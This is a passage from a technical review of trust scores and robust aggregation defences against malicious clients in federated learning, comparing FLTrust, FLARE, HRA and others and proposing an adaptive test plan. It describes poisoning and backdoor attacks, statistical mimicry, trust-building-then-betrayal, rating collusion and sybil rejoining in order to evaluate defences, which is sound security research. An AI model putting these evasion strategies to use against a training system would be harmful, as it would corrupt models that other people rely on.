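|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 46% | 76% | 75% | 82% |
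| Label flipping | 79% | 44% | 73% | 55% | 82% |
| Krum attack | 76% | 10% | 48% | 36% | 82% |
| Trim attack | 19% | 49% | 28% | 25% | 80% |
| Adaptive attack on FLTrust | 10% | 42% | 31% | 18% | 80% |

Krum does no better than guessing under the attack that targets it, and the Trim attack makes models trained with the trimmed mean or the median nearly useless. FLTrust's accuracy stays within four percentage points of what plain averaging achieves without attackers. The scaling attack, which amplifies a backdoor, succeeds 2% of the time against FLTrust, 7% against Krum and 96% against the trimmed mean and the median.

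The advantage is much smaller when the data are easy and the attack is simple. Under label flipping on MNIST, the trimmed mean and the median reached 94–95% and FLTrust 95–96%. On tissue images under the scaling attack, the median did slightly better than FLTrust, with 89% accuracy compared with 86%, and a backdoor success rate of 1% compared with 3%.

The adaptive test of FLTrust is less convincing than it looks, because the search for an adaptive attack may have found nothing better than its starting point, the Trim attack. To two decimal places, the two attacks did the same damage to FLTrust on all six test sets. The search tries 100 random changes for each malicious client, which is very few for a model with many thousands of parameters. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

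FLTrust also withstood far more attackers than the older rules. On non-IID MNIST, the trimmed mean and the median had error rates above 85% once 40% of clients used the Krum attack. Under the adaptive attack, FLTrust was nearly as accurate as plain averaging with no attack, even when about 60% of clients were malicious on three of the test sets and about 40% on the others. This fits the theory, since a root dataset removes the need for an honest majority.

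The drawback is that the method depends on its root dataset. Cao and colleagues made this dataset less representative by drawing more of its 100 examples from a single class. On CIFAR-10, a balanced root dataset has about ten examples per class.

| Root examples from one class | No attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 80% |
| 40% | 82% | 73% |
| 60% | 79% | 32% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |

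At 60%, the model looks almost normal until someone attacks it, so an operator who checks FLTrust only in ordinary use could miss a serious weakness in the root data.

The root dataset is more useful as a reference than as training data. Training on the root examples alone gave 79% accuracy on non-IID MNIST, compared with 95% for FLTrust. When the server added its own update to the average with a trust score of 1, accuracy under the adaptive attack fell from 94% to 6%.

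### FLARE and attacks that imitate honest clients

Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE with 100 clients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They ran each experiment five times. The main attack tests used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. This parameter controls how evenly the classes are spread over clients, and lower values mean more uneven data.

Two of their attacks imitate honest clients. In ALIE, short for "A Little Is Enough", malicious clients estimate the mean and spread of honest updates, then send synthetic updates that lean in a harmful direction but remain statistically plausible. In statistical mimicry, which Younesi and colleagues designed themselves, a malicious client sends

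$$\tilde g = (1-\alpha)\,g_{\text{honest}} + \alpha\,(\hat\mu + \epsilon) + \gamma d .$$

Here $g_{\text{honest}}$ is the update the client would have sent if honest, $\hat\mu$ is the client's estimate of the average honest update, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The share $\alpha$ is between 0.2 and 0.5. The last term is a push in a fixed harmful direction $d$, too small to notice in one round but repeated every round.

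The table shows the accuracy that the paper reports with 20% of clients malicious.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 91.7% | 87.5% | 83.7% |
| Random noise | 90.6% | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Scaled-up updates | 91.9% | 89.4% | 85.5% |
| Alternating good and bad behaviour | 92.5% | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| Statistical mimicry | 82.6% | 71.5% | 51.1% |
| ALIE | 86.3% | 29.3% | 22.6% |

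FLARE resists the first four attacks, loses a lot of accuracy under mimicry, and fails under ALIE on the two harder datasets, where its accuracy is 29.3% and 22.6%. Younesi and colleagues say that its accuracy under ALIE is still the best, or close to the best, on all three datasets. If so, the defences it was compared with also fail on the harder two.

The last two rows should be read with caution because the paper reports almost the same numbers elsewhere as F1 scores for detecting malicious clients. On CIFAR-10 under ALIE, for example, the F1 score is 0.293 and the accuracy is 29.3%. The paper also reports a detection F1 score of 0.958 on MNIST with no attack, but that score is undefined when there are no malicious clients. The F1 scores may instead measure how well the trained model classifies images, which would explain the repeated numbers.

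The reported loss supports the conclusion that ALIE breaks FLARE. On CIFAR-10, it rises from 1.49 without an attack to 3.85 under ALIE. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, the trained model has a higher loss than one that gives all ten classes equal probability, which would score 2.30.

Younesi and colleagues compare FLARE with seven other methods, including FedAvg, Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. They plot the results and describe the differences as rough margins, such as an F1 score 15–30% higher than that of the best other method. Some of these comparisons are hard to interpret because they include detection scores for FedAvg, which never flags a client. Younesi and colleagues tuned FLARE's settings with a grid search, but they don't describe a similar search for the other methods.

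In one experiment on CIFAR-10, malicious clients sent random noise, and FLARE's accuracy fell from 92.2% when they made up 5% of clients to 85.1% when they made up 30%. With 30% malicious clients, accuracy was 76.7% when the server accepted or rejected clients outright instead of weighting them. This supports gradual weights over a hard cut-off within FLARE, but random noise is among the easiest attacks for a robust rule to remove.

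### HRA with seven malicious clients out of ten

Sheikhi and colleagues made seven of their ten clients malicious. The task was to separate attacks from harmless network traffic, first in data from a private 5G network and then in a public benchmark. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Method | 5G network | Public benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 98.7% | 96.6% |
| Bulyan | 96.2% | 88.7% |
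| FLTrust | 74.0% | 80.7% |
| Median | 71.2% | 57.2% |
| Geometric median | 53.3% | 86.8% |
| Plain averaging | 47.3% | 65.1% |
| Krum | 23.7% | 49.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 22.9% | 52.1% |

Bulyan selects central updates much as Krum does, then takes a trimmed mean of them. The table also omits a method called FLARE, which scored 60.6% and 66.1%, because it is an older method from 2022 and is unrelated to the FLARE by Younesi and colleagues.

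With ten clients, Krum's guarantee covers at most three bad ones, and the median needs an honest majority. The experiment therefore tests these rules when their assumptions fail, so it doesn't show which defence works best when they hold. The paper also doesn't report the number of attackers used in Krum's formula.

HRA has no guarantee under these conditions either. It probably succeeded because the malicious clients used several attacks, which would have scattered their updates while the three honest clients' updates stayed close together. If all seven malicious clients had sent the same harmful update, the geometric median would have been that update, and HRA would have given the attackers full trust.

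Accuracy is also a poor measure for these data. HRA's precision, recall and accuracy on the public benchmark imply that about 12% of the test records are attacks. A model that labels everything harmless would be right about 88% of the time, almost the same as Bulyan and better than every other rival method. HRA's 96.6% accuracy is a real improvement, since HRA finds 92% of the attacks and Bulyan finds 29%.

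Some of the published numbers contradict one another. On the 5G data, the trimmed mean has a precision of 92%, a recall of 50% and an accuracy of 22.9%. With that precision and recall, accuracy can't be below 46%, so the figures may come from different runs. The p-value for HRA against Krum is 0.66, which would mean no detectable difference, but the reported averages differ by 75 points. With the reported standard deviation of 18 points, a paired t-test would give a p-value below 0.001.

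### RepuNet and the trust-aware deep Q-network

RepuNet is a reputation system for decentralised federated learning, in which clients exchange updates without a central server. Younesi and colleagues compared it with FLARE and found that FLARE performed better under all six attacks, but they report RepuNet's results only in charts. They also describe RepuNet as sensitive to collusion and noisy measurements, which they attribute partly to its decentralised design. RepuNet wasn't designed for the central-server system in which they tested it, so the result is weak evidence about reputation systems in general.

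The experiments in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* compare the deep Q-network with three other learned or random controllers, but not with FedAvg, Krum or FLTrust, so they can't support the paper's claim that the method substantially outperforms robust aggregation rules. The data split also strongly affected the results. Lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.5% to 46.5% and raised the backdoor's success rate from 41.3% to 61.1%.

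### Peer-relative trust under label flipping

Shrestha and Joshi ran the most carefully controlled comparison, training a digit classifier on MNIST with 50 clients. Ten of the clients relabelled every digit as the next one up throughout training. The server selected ten clients per round for 100 rounds.

The server applies each update to the shared model and measures the change in accuracy on 1,000 validation images. It then compares this change with the median change among the round's ten clients. An honest client with unusual data can therefore lower accuracy and still get a reasonable score, as long as its update isn't much worse than the others. Shrestha's earlier theoretical framework was stricter and rejected any update that lowered accuracy.

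Shrestha and Joshi tested three ways to use the score. The simplest weights clients by the current round's score alone. The second uses a trust score that also includes past consistency, similarity to the median update and participation. The third screens out updates with an extremely low score or a suspicious direction or length, then takes a trust-weighted trimmed mean of the rest. The table gives final accuracy and its standard deviation over five runs.

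| Method | No attack, Dirichlet 0.5 | Attack, Dirichlet 0.5 | Attack, Dirichlet 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 98.6% | 72.8 ± 32.8% | 79.6 ± 17.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 98.5% | 77.5 ± 28.3% | 89.4 ± 10.4% |
| Current-round score | Not tested | 98.4 ± 0.1% | 96.5 ± 1.5% |
| Trust score | 98.5% | 98.4 ± 0.1% | 96.4 ± 1.4% |
| Trust score with screening | 98.5% | 98.4 ± 0.2% | 95.3 ± 1.6% |

Averaged over all of training, FedAvg's accuracy was 80.7% with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and 78.5% with 0.1, which makes the data more uneven. FedAvg seems to do better with more uneven data at the end of training, but this probably reflects which clients the server drew in the last few rounds.

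The current-round score does as well as the trust score that remembers earlier rounds, with slightly higher average accuracy during training (95.1% against 94.8% with moderately uneven data, and 89.1% against 88.2% with very uneven data). Remembering earlier rounds added little because the attackers misbehaved in every round, and the server could detect them each time using the validation images. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using clean server data than for using reputation. FLTrust, which also uses clean server data and no history, would have been the most informative comparison, but the experiment didn't include it.

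Weighting can protect the model without excluding anyone. In the version with screening, with the Dirichlet parameter at 0.5, honest clients' trust settled at about 0.48 and attackers' trust fell to about 0.03. If the server weighted eight honest clients and two attackers by these scores, the attackers would together hold about 1.5% of the weight.

Screening makes more errors when data are uneven. The server receives 1,000 updates over 100 rounds, about 800 of them honest. Applying the reported rejection rates to these numbers gives:

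| Updates rejected | Dirichlet 0.5 | Dirichlet 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, of about 200 | 192 | 177 |
| Honest, of about 800 | 78 | 185 |

With very uneven data, a rejected update is slightly more likely to be honest than malicious. Shrestha and Joshi don't report which honest clients had the most updates rejected, but they note that it might be those with small or highly skewed datasets. They argue that screening is still useful where clients are rewarded for accepted updates, since weighting alone would pay attackers for every update. With such rewards, a wrongly rejected client also loses money.

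### The results side by side

The table below gives accuracy for each study's main trust method and for the best robust rule in the same test.

| Test | Malicious clients | FedAvg | Best robust rule | Trust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, MNIST, label flipping | 20% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Shrestha and Joshi, MNIST, label flipping, Dirichlet 0.5 | 20% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 98.4% |
| Shrestha and Joshi, MNIST, label flipping, Dirichlet 0.1 | 20% | 79.6% | 89.4% | 95.3% |
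| Younesi and colleagues, MNIST, label flipping | 20% | Plotted only | Plotted only | 91.7% |
| Cao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, label flipping | 20% | 79% | 73% | 82% |
| Younesi and colleagues, CIFAR-10, label flipping | 20% | Plotted only | Plotted only | 87.5% |
| Sheikhi and colleagues, 5G traffic, several attacks | 70% | 47.3% | 96.2% | 98.7% |
| *Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, CIFAR-10, backdoor | 20% | Not tested | Not tested | 61.5% |

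Only figures in the same row are comparable, as the first two rows show. Both tests use MNIST, non-IID data, label flipping and 20% malicious clients, but plain averaging reaches 94% accuracy in Cao and colleagues' test and 72.8% in Shrestha and Joshi's. A defence can therefore improve accuracy very little in the first test. In that test, every client takes part in every round and trains for a single step, so exactly a fifth of the updates are always malicious. Shrestha and Joshi's server draws ten of 50 clients each round, and each trains on all its data. By chance, half or more of the ten will be malicious in about two rounds out of 100, and one such round near the end can ruin the final model.

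For the same reason, FLARE's higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 (87.5%, against 82% for FLTrust) and lower accuracy on MNIST (91.7%) don't show which method is better. The two papers use different networks, training lengths and data splits.

### When a robust rule is enough

The median and the trimmed mean do about as well as a trust score against label flipping on MNIST with full participation, and neither needs server data, past records or thresholds for each signal. Robust rules like these are also easier to check in advance, because their assumptions concern the number of attackers and the variation between honest updates. They do worst when the data are non-IID or when the attacker designs updates for the rule in use.

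Trust scores help most when they add information the rule lacks. In these experiments, clean server data make the largest difference, while the benefit of history is less clear. Adding reputation to the distance test raised accuracy considerably in HRA, but Shrestha and Joshi found no benefit from it. The experiments differ in many ways, but Shrestha and Joshi's validation data already exposed the attackers in each round, while HRA relied on distances between updates.

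Combining a trust score with a limit on update length is almost always worthwhile. When Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on non-IID MNIST without rescaling updates, accuracy under the scaling attack fell from 95% to 6%. A version that shortened long updates but left short ones alone reached 94% under every attack, so lengthening short updates helped little. In FLARE, removing the length limit lowered accuracy by 3.9% on average.

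In Shrestha and Joshi's experiments, combining trust, screening and trimming lowered accuracy by about one percentage point when data were very uneven, because each extra filter removed more honest updates. A sensible starting point is therefore to use a length limit and a gradual weight, rejecting only updates that are clearly harmful.

### How realistic the attackers are

Nearly all these tests make a fifth or more of the clients malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the highest plausible share for data poisoning on phones at 0.1%. A simulation with 100 clients can't represent this, since a single attacker is 1%. Larger shares are more plausible among a few dozen organisations, although 20% would still mean that someone controls four of twenty hospitals.

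When a smaller share of clients is malicious, wrongly rejecting honest updates matters more. Shrestha and Joshi's screening rejected 10.1% of honest updates when there were no attackers and the Dirichlet parameter was 0.5. If that rate held, one client in 1,000 were malicious, and the screening still caught 96% of malicious updates, only about one rejected update in 100 would be malicious.

Reputation scores also benefit from the small, fixed groups of clients in these tests. In FLARE's experiments, each client takes part about 20 times. In a system with a million phones and ten participants per round, 200 rounds would use at most 2,000 phones, nearly all of them only once. That is too few appearances to build a reputation, so the results apply more to groups of organisations than to phones.

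### Who ran the tests

Each method's main result comes from its designers, who also chose the attacks. Sheikhi and colleagues used attacks that move models a long way, which favours a distance test, while Shrestha and Joshi used persistent label flipping, which favours a score based on validation accuracy. Younesi and colleagues, to their credit, included attacks that make FLARE fail.

The data are also narrow. Most tests use small images, and the experimenters usually created the differences between clients by dividing one dataset. The phone-sensor test is an exception, because each of its 30 clients is a real person. In that test, FLTrust stayed at 95–96% accuracy under every attack. The trimmed mean and the median matched it under label flipping, but fell to 64% and 87% respectively under the Trim attack. The classifier was simple, and Cao and colleagues report each result as a single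 figure, without the variation between runs.

FLTrust comes closest to having been independently tested, because other researchers have compared their own methods with it. In Sheikhi and colleagues' 5G test it averaged 74.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 24.2 points, whereas its designers had found it reliable even when most clients were malicious. Sheikhi and colleagues don't say how large or representative the root dataset was. A poor root dataset alone can make FLTrust fail, so their result could reflect a real weakness or an unsuitable set-up.

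## Testing the score against clients that adapt to it

Once a trust score decides how much a client's update counts, a malicious client has a reason to earn a good one. Most published tests leave this out. In the experiments by Shrestha and Joshi, the attackers flip labels in every round, and trust has no effect on which clients the server selects. This design makes the comparison between methods cleaner, but it means that attackers cannot get selected more often by behaving well. Success in such a test shows that a score can identify clients that do not try to keep it high.

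Malicious clients can build up trust and then betray it, and Sheikhi and colleagues point out that they can also collude to raise one another's ratings. FLTrust and FLARE do report tests against adaptive attackers, but FLTrust keeps no reputation for clients to build up.

### Good behaviour followed by betrayal

In *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of a worker that earns trust and then abuses it. They used reputation to decide which phones or vehicles could join a training task, and every worker started at 0.5. In the test, one worker behaved well for six tasks to raise its reputation, then misbehaved with probability 0.8.

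If reputation were just the share of good tasks, this worker's six good tasks would keep its score up for some time. The score would fall to 0.5 only after ten more tasks, about two of them good, which would make eight good tasks out of 16. Kang and colleagues proposed a rule that gives recent events more weight and also uses the opinions of other organisations that have employed the worker. Under this rule, the worker's reputation fell faster at first than under the two rules they compared it with. After 12 iterations, it fell faster under one of those two, which considers only the balance of good and bad events. Kang and colleagues warn that this simpler rule is too sensitive to current bad events and penalises good workers for honest mistakes.

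A worker that misbehaves four times out of five is easy to catch. The experiment measures how fast the worker's reputation falls, but not how much harm the worker does while it is falling.

Bouchiha and Blanc varied the timing, starting a backdoor attack in round 0, 30 or 60. The later start barely changed accuracy or the attack's success rate, and the defences still caught at least 98% of malicious updates. But they rejected more honest ones:

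| Attack starts | Honest updates rejected by Multi-Krum | By R2CFL |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 7% | 0% |
| Round 30 | 18% | 7% |
| Round 60 | 26% | 13% |

Bouchiha and Blanc suggest that a late attacker has more time to blend in. Multi-Krum's fixed quota is a simpler explanation. It rejects seven of the 20 workers in every round. When six of them attack, only one rejection falls on an honest worker, but when nobody attacks, all seven fall on workers who are behaving honestly. If the attack starts in round 60 and lasts until round 100, the share of honest updates rejected is

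$$\frac{60 \times 7 + 40 \times 1}{60 \times 20 + 40 \times 14} = 26\% .$$

The same count gives 7% and 18% for the earlier starts. It also reproduces R2CFL's figures, using the 19% of updates that R2CFL rejects when there are no attackers. So during the quiet rounds, honest workers lose reputation to false alarms, and a patient attacker loses no more than they do.

### How much bad behaviour an asymmetric rule tolerates

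An attacker can also alternate between good and bad rounds. A designer whose rule lowers scores faster than it raises them can check how much of this the rule allows. Suppose a good round adds $u$ to the score and a detected bad round subtracts $d$. If a share $b$ of a client's rounds are bad and the server detects all of them, the score changes by an average of

$$(1-b)\,u - b\,d$$

per round. It has no long-run decline as long as

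$$b \le \frac{u}{u+d} .$$

With $u=0.05$ and $d=0.20$, the limit is 0.20, or one round in five. If the server detects only a share $q$ of bad rounds and counts the rest as good, the limit becomes $u/(q(u+d))$. If it detects half of them, the limit doubles to 0.40. If it detects a fifth or fewer, a client can misbehave in every round without its score declining in the long run.

False alarms lower an honest client's score in the same way, so a designer can't raise $d$ until no attacker can benefit. The limit $u/(u+d)$ has to stay above the rate of false alarms, which the designer can measure in a trial with known clients. Shrestha and Joshi's screening rejected 23% of honest updates on very uneven data, which would already be too many with these step sizes.

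Because the score has an upper limit, its average also depends on when bad rounds occur. A client that starts at 1 and has one bad round in every five drops to 0.80, then returns to 1 after four good rounds, so it enters each bad round with full trust. An honest client's false alarms come at irregular intervals, and two in a row lower its score from 1 to 0.60. Good rounds it completed while already at the limit didn't raise its score. The honest client can therefore have a lower average score even if its false alarms are only as frequent as the other client's bad rounds.

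For a rule that multiplies the score, the limit is calculated from the logarithms of the factors. With the factors that Assumpcao and Villas use, 0.85 after a bad round and 1.2 after a good one, a client can have bad rounds up to 53% of the time. Reducing the factor for a good round to 1.05 would lower the limit to 23%.

### Small persistent bias

Attackers that push the model slightly in one direction every round may not look bad in any single round. *Federated Art Chase (2026)* reports FLTrust's scores over 50 rounds with ten clients, some of them attackers of this kind. Honest clients averaged 0.38 to 0.43, and clients with poisoned data averaged 0.16 to 0.29. Every client had a positive score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded any of them. The poisoned updates still agreed with the server's own update in most directions.

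If six honest clients score 0.40 and four malicious ones 0.22, the malicious clients hold 27% of the weight instead of 40%. That reduction was enough in these experiments, where the attack's success rate stayed near zero until all ten clients were malicious. FLTrust also rescales every update to the length of the server's own, which probably helped. But with 27% of the weight, malicious clients could still introduce a small bias that adds up over hundreds of rounds. To measure this, a tester needs to compare a long run that includes the bias with an otherwise identical run that doesn't, because the difference in any single round may be too small to notice.

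### Collusion over ratings

Malicious clients can coordinate their updates and, where clients rate one another, their ratings. Von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues (2024), in *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning*, point out that a reputation system gives attackers a new target. In their system, which has no central server, ten participants rate one another by how similar their models are, and a shared ledger averages the ratings.

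They tested false ratings by having malicious participants submit random numbers from the fifth of ten rounds onwards. The system cut those participants' reputations to zero, which is encouraging, but random ratings are easy to find because they disagree with everyone else's. A group that agrees on its ratings is harder to deal with. Suppose six honest participants rate each other 0.9 and four malicious ones 0.1, while the malicious ones do the reverse. Averaging gives each honest participant 0.54 and each malicious one 0.37, so the gap shrinks from 0.8 to about 0.18. Taking the median instead restores the full gap here, but it fails once colluders make up most of a participant's raters. Von der Assen and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the participants are malicious.

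A server that computes every signal itself avoids this problem with ratings, but it then has to be honest. Bouchiha and Blanc's threat model excludes collusion with whoever combines the updates.

### New and multiple identities

Assumpcao and Villas start every client at the maximum reputation of 1, so a client would gain by rejoining under another name after a single penalty. Kang and colleagues start workers at 0.5, so a worker would gain by rejoining only once its score fell below that. Younesi and colleagues assume that clients can't forge identities, so their tests of FLARE don't cover clients that do.

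In practice, somebody has to check clients' identities, which a group of hospitals can do through contracts and registered keys. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* notes that identity-based cryptography gives stronger protection against attackers who reconnect, but doesn't track how trustworthy clients are over time. An operator who relies on reputation therefore needs both identity checks and trust scores.

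Open systems can make identities expensive instead. Witt, Heyer and colleagues (2022), in *Decentral and Incentivized Federated Learning Frameworks*, reviewed 40 designs that use blockchains to coordinate and pay clients. They argue that an operator can't expect pseudonymous clients to act altruistically. Some blockchains require a deposit that participants lose if they misbehave, and Bouchiha and Blanc suggest that workers in their system might provide collateral too.

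A deposit discourages an attack if the chance of detection multiplied by the deposit is greater than the attacker's expected gain. Setting the deposit therefore requires an estimate of that gain, and false alarms cost honest clients money. If the server wrongly accuses an honest client in 1% of rounds, independently, and one accusation forfeits the deposit, the client has a 63% chance of losing it within 100 rounds. Requiring several detections before forfeiture would protect honest clients better but give attackers more rounds to do harm.

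### Limits on influence and what they cost

Capping each client's weight reduces the damage a client can do if it turns malicious, however much trust it has earned. With 100 clients, a 2% cap allows each one at most twice an equal share. The cap also limits the influence of honest clients with a lot of useful data, such as a hospital that holds 10% of all examples. Its protection depends on identity checks, since one attacker with ten accepted identities could hold 20% of the weight.

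Longer penalties reduce how often a client can misbehave. Suppose a score can't rise during the ten rounds after a detected bad round. With $u=0.05$ and $d=0.20$, a client then needs 14 good rounds to make up for one bad one, so it can misbehave in only one round in 15, rather than one in five, without losing trust over time. But if an honest client has random false alarms in 10% of its rounds, its score would rise under the original rule and fall over time under this one, because new alarms keep extending the penalty.

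The server can also limit how fast a client's weight rises. It should not limit how fast the weight falls, because that would prolong a traitor's influence after the server had noticed the attack. If a weight can rise by at most 2% of its full value per round, a client excluded because of a broken sensor needs 50 rounds to return to full weight after the repair.

Some rules deliberately protect clients with long records. This is fair to an honest client that makes one mistake, but it also softens the penalty for an attacker that spent months preparing. In R2CFL, the more tasks a worker has completed, the more its old reputation counts. Suppose a veteran and a newcomer both have a reputation of 0.9 and score 0.1 on their latest task. If the rule gives the old reputation a weight of 0.5 for the veteran and 0.1 for the newcomer, the veteran drops to 0.50 and the newcomer to 0.18.

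### Choosing weights for the worst betrayal

In 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *When Zero-Trust Meets Federated Learning*, proposed setting weights on the assumption that any trusted client might turn. The server rates each client's behaviour as dissatisfying, neutral or satisfying, and older ratings gradually count for less. It excludes clients whose trust $V_k$ is below a threshold, then chooses the others' weights $p_k$ to minimise the worst loss that a single betrayal could cause:

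$$\min_{p}\ \max_k\ \bigl[A_1\,p_k\sigma_k + A_2\,(p_k\sigma_k)^2\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k p_k V_k \ge \theta,\quad \sum_k p_k = 1 .$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the noise that client $k$ would add to its update, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are positive constants, and $\theta$ is the lowest acceptable average trust.

If every client could add equally strong noise, this amounts to minimizing the largest weight. Suppose three clients have trust of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With $\theta=0.7$, each gets a third of the weight, because their unweighted average trust of 0.73 is already above $\theta$. With $\theta=0.8$, the first two get 42.9% each, despite the first client's better record, and the third gets 14.3%. Raising $\theta$ gives more protection against clients that already look unreliable, but less against betrayal by clients that look reliable.

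One of the published formulas makes $\sigma_k$ inversely proportional to $p_k$. The weights would then cancel out of the worst-case loss, leaving nothing to optimise, so the method makes sense only if $\sigma_k$ is fixed in advance.

In a simulation with 50 clients on MNIST, one trusted client began adding noise. Training loss was lower with the optimised weights than with no defence, but higher than without the betrayal. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the method with a simple weight cap or a limit on update length. The method also considers only one traitor at a time. If five of 50 equally weighted clients betray the system at the same time, they hold 10% of the weight.

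### A repeated game between server and attacker

*StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) models an attacker that responds to the server. In each round, the attacker chooses how strongly its clients should work against training, trading off the damage against the weight those clients would lose. The server chooses the clients' weights. Neither side sees the other's choice, so each estimates it from the model's loss on its own set of 1,000 images.

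The experiments used ten clients and ran for 50 rounds. On MNIST, StratFL kept accuracy above 99% with up to 70% of clients malicious, while the median and the trimmed mean fell to 10% once half were malicious. But with up to 40% malicious, every method reached about 99%, so at these more plausible shares the MNIST test shows no benefit from modelling the attacker. On CIFAR-10, StratFL still lost the least accuracy for malicious shares up to 50%.

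FLTrust did better than StratFL when the attacker controlled the largest shares of clients. Twarakavi and Nadendla attribute this to FLTrust's training on the server, which they call an unreasonable assumption in most deployments. But StratFL also needs labelled validation data on the server.

The experiments also don't test an attacker that cooperates for a long time before interfering. The simulated attacker interferes from the start, and the server's estimates settle within ten rounds. Implementers should check the printed formula for the server's suspicion, because it gives a higher value to clients that reduce the loss, while the text describes a high value as a sign of an attack.

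### When attackers also use history

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) showed that attackers can defeat centred clipping, a defence that uses past updates, by using the same history. Clients can work out the defence's reference point in advance because it is the previous round's aggregate.

Their repair, sequential centred clipping, makes the reference point harder to predict:

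1. The server sorts clients by how similar their updates are to the previous aggregate and divides them into clusters.
2. It forms small groups by drawing one client at random from each cluster.
3. It averages the first group's updates, clips the average around the reference point, and uses the result as the reference point for the next group.

With 25 clients and groups of three, the reference point changes up to nine times in a round. Özfatura and colleagues report that changing it this way improved accuracy under all the attacks they tested, with five malicious clients out of 25. The method is weaker when malicious clients are in different clusters, because several of them can then be placed in the same group. They recommend combining it with worker momentum. A reputation system could similarly vary the validation examples it uses to score clients, so that clients can't prepare for a known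 test.

### An adaptive test plan

A test should begin with a written statement of what the attacker knows. It is reasonable to assume the attacker at least knows the scoring rule, since many rules are public. Some servers, such as FedMHAR's, also send clients their scores, which lets an attacker see how much bad behaviour the server tolerates.

| What to vary | Cases to run | What to report |
|---|---|---|
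| Knowledge | No knowledge of the score; knows the rule; also sees its own score | Accuracy and backdoor success |
| Timing | Bad from the start; bad only after earning full trust; bad in a share of rounds below, at and above $u/(u+d)$ | Weight held during bad rounds |
| Identities | One client; a coordinated group; a client that rejoins after a penalty | Combined weight of all its identities |
| Honest clients | Steady, drifting, temporarily faulty, permanently unusual | Weight lost and rounds needed to recover it |

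Filling in this table means writing a threat model, although the score itself can still be attack-agnostic. Choosing the size of a coordinated group requires deciding how many clients an attacker could control, and including a client that rejoins requires deciding whether the registration process would allow it. The tester also has to decide how quickly attackers can move between clients, since no reputation helps if the bad clients change every round.

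The test should include honest clients whose data change in the same round that the attacker starts attacking. The tester can then see whether a setting that removes the attacker within five rounds also removes an honest client, such as a hospital with a new scanner. If trust will influence client selection in the deployed system, it should also influence selection in the test, because an attacker that behaves well will then be selected more often as well as given more weight.

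The result should include the damage done before detection. One simple measure adds up the malicious client's weight multiplied by the length of its update, from its first bad round $t_0$ to the round $t_1$ in which the server excludes it:

$$H = \sum_{t=t_0}^{t_1} p^t\,\lVert \Delta^t \rVert .$$

Suppose all updates have length 1. A server that gives a trusted client 20% of the weight and excludes it after three bad rounds has $H=0.6$. A server that caps the client at 2% and needs ten bad rounds has $H=0.2$. The second server takes more than three times as long to detect the attack but allows a third as much malicious influence. Since $H$ doesn't measure how harmful each update's direction is, the tester should also compare the final model with one from an identical run in which the client stayed honest.
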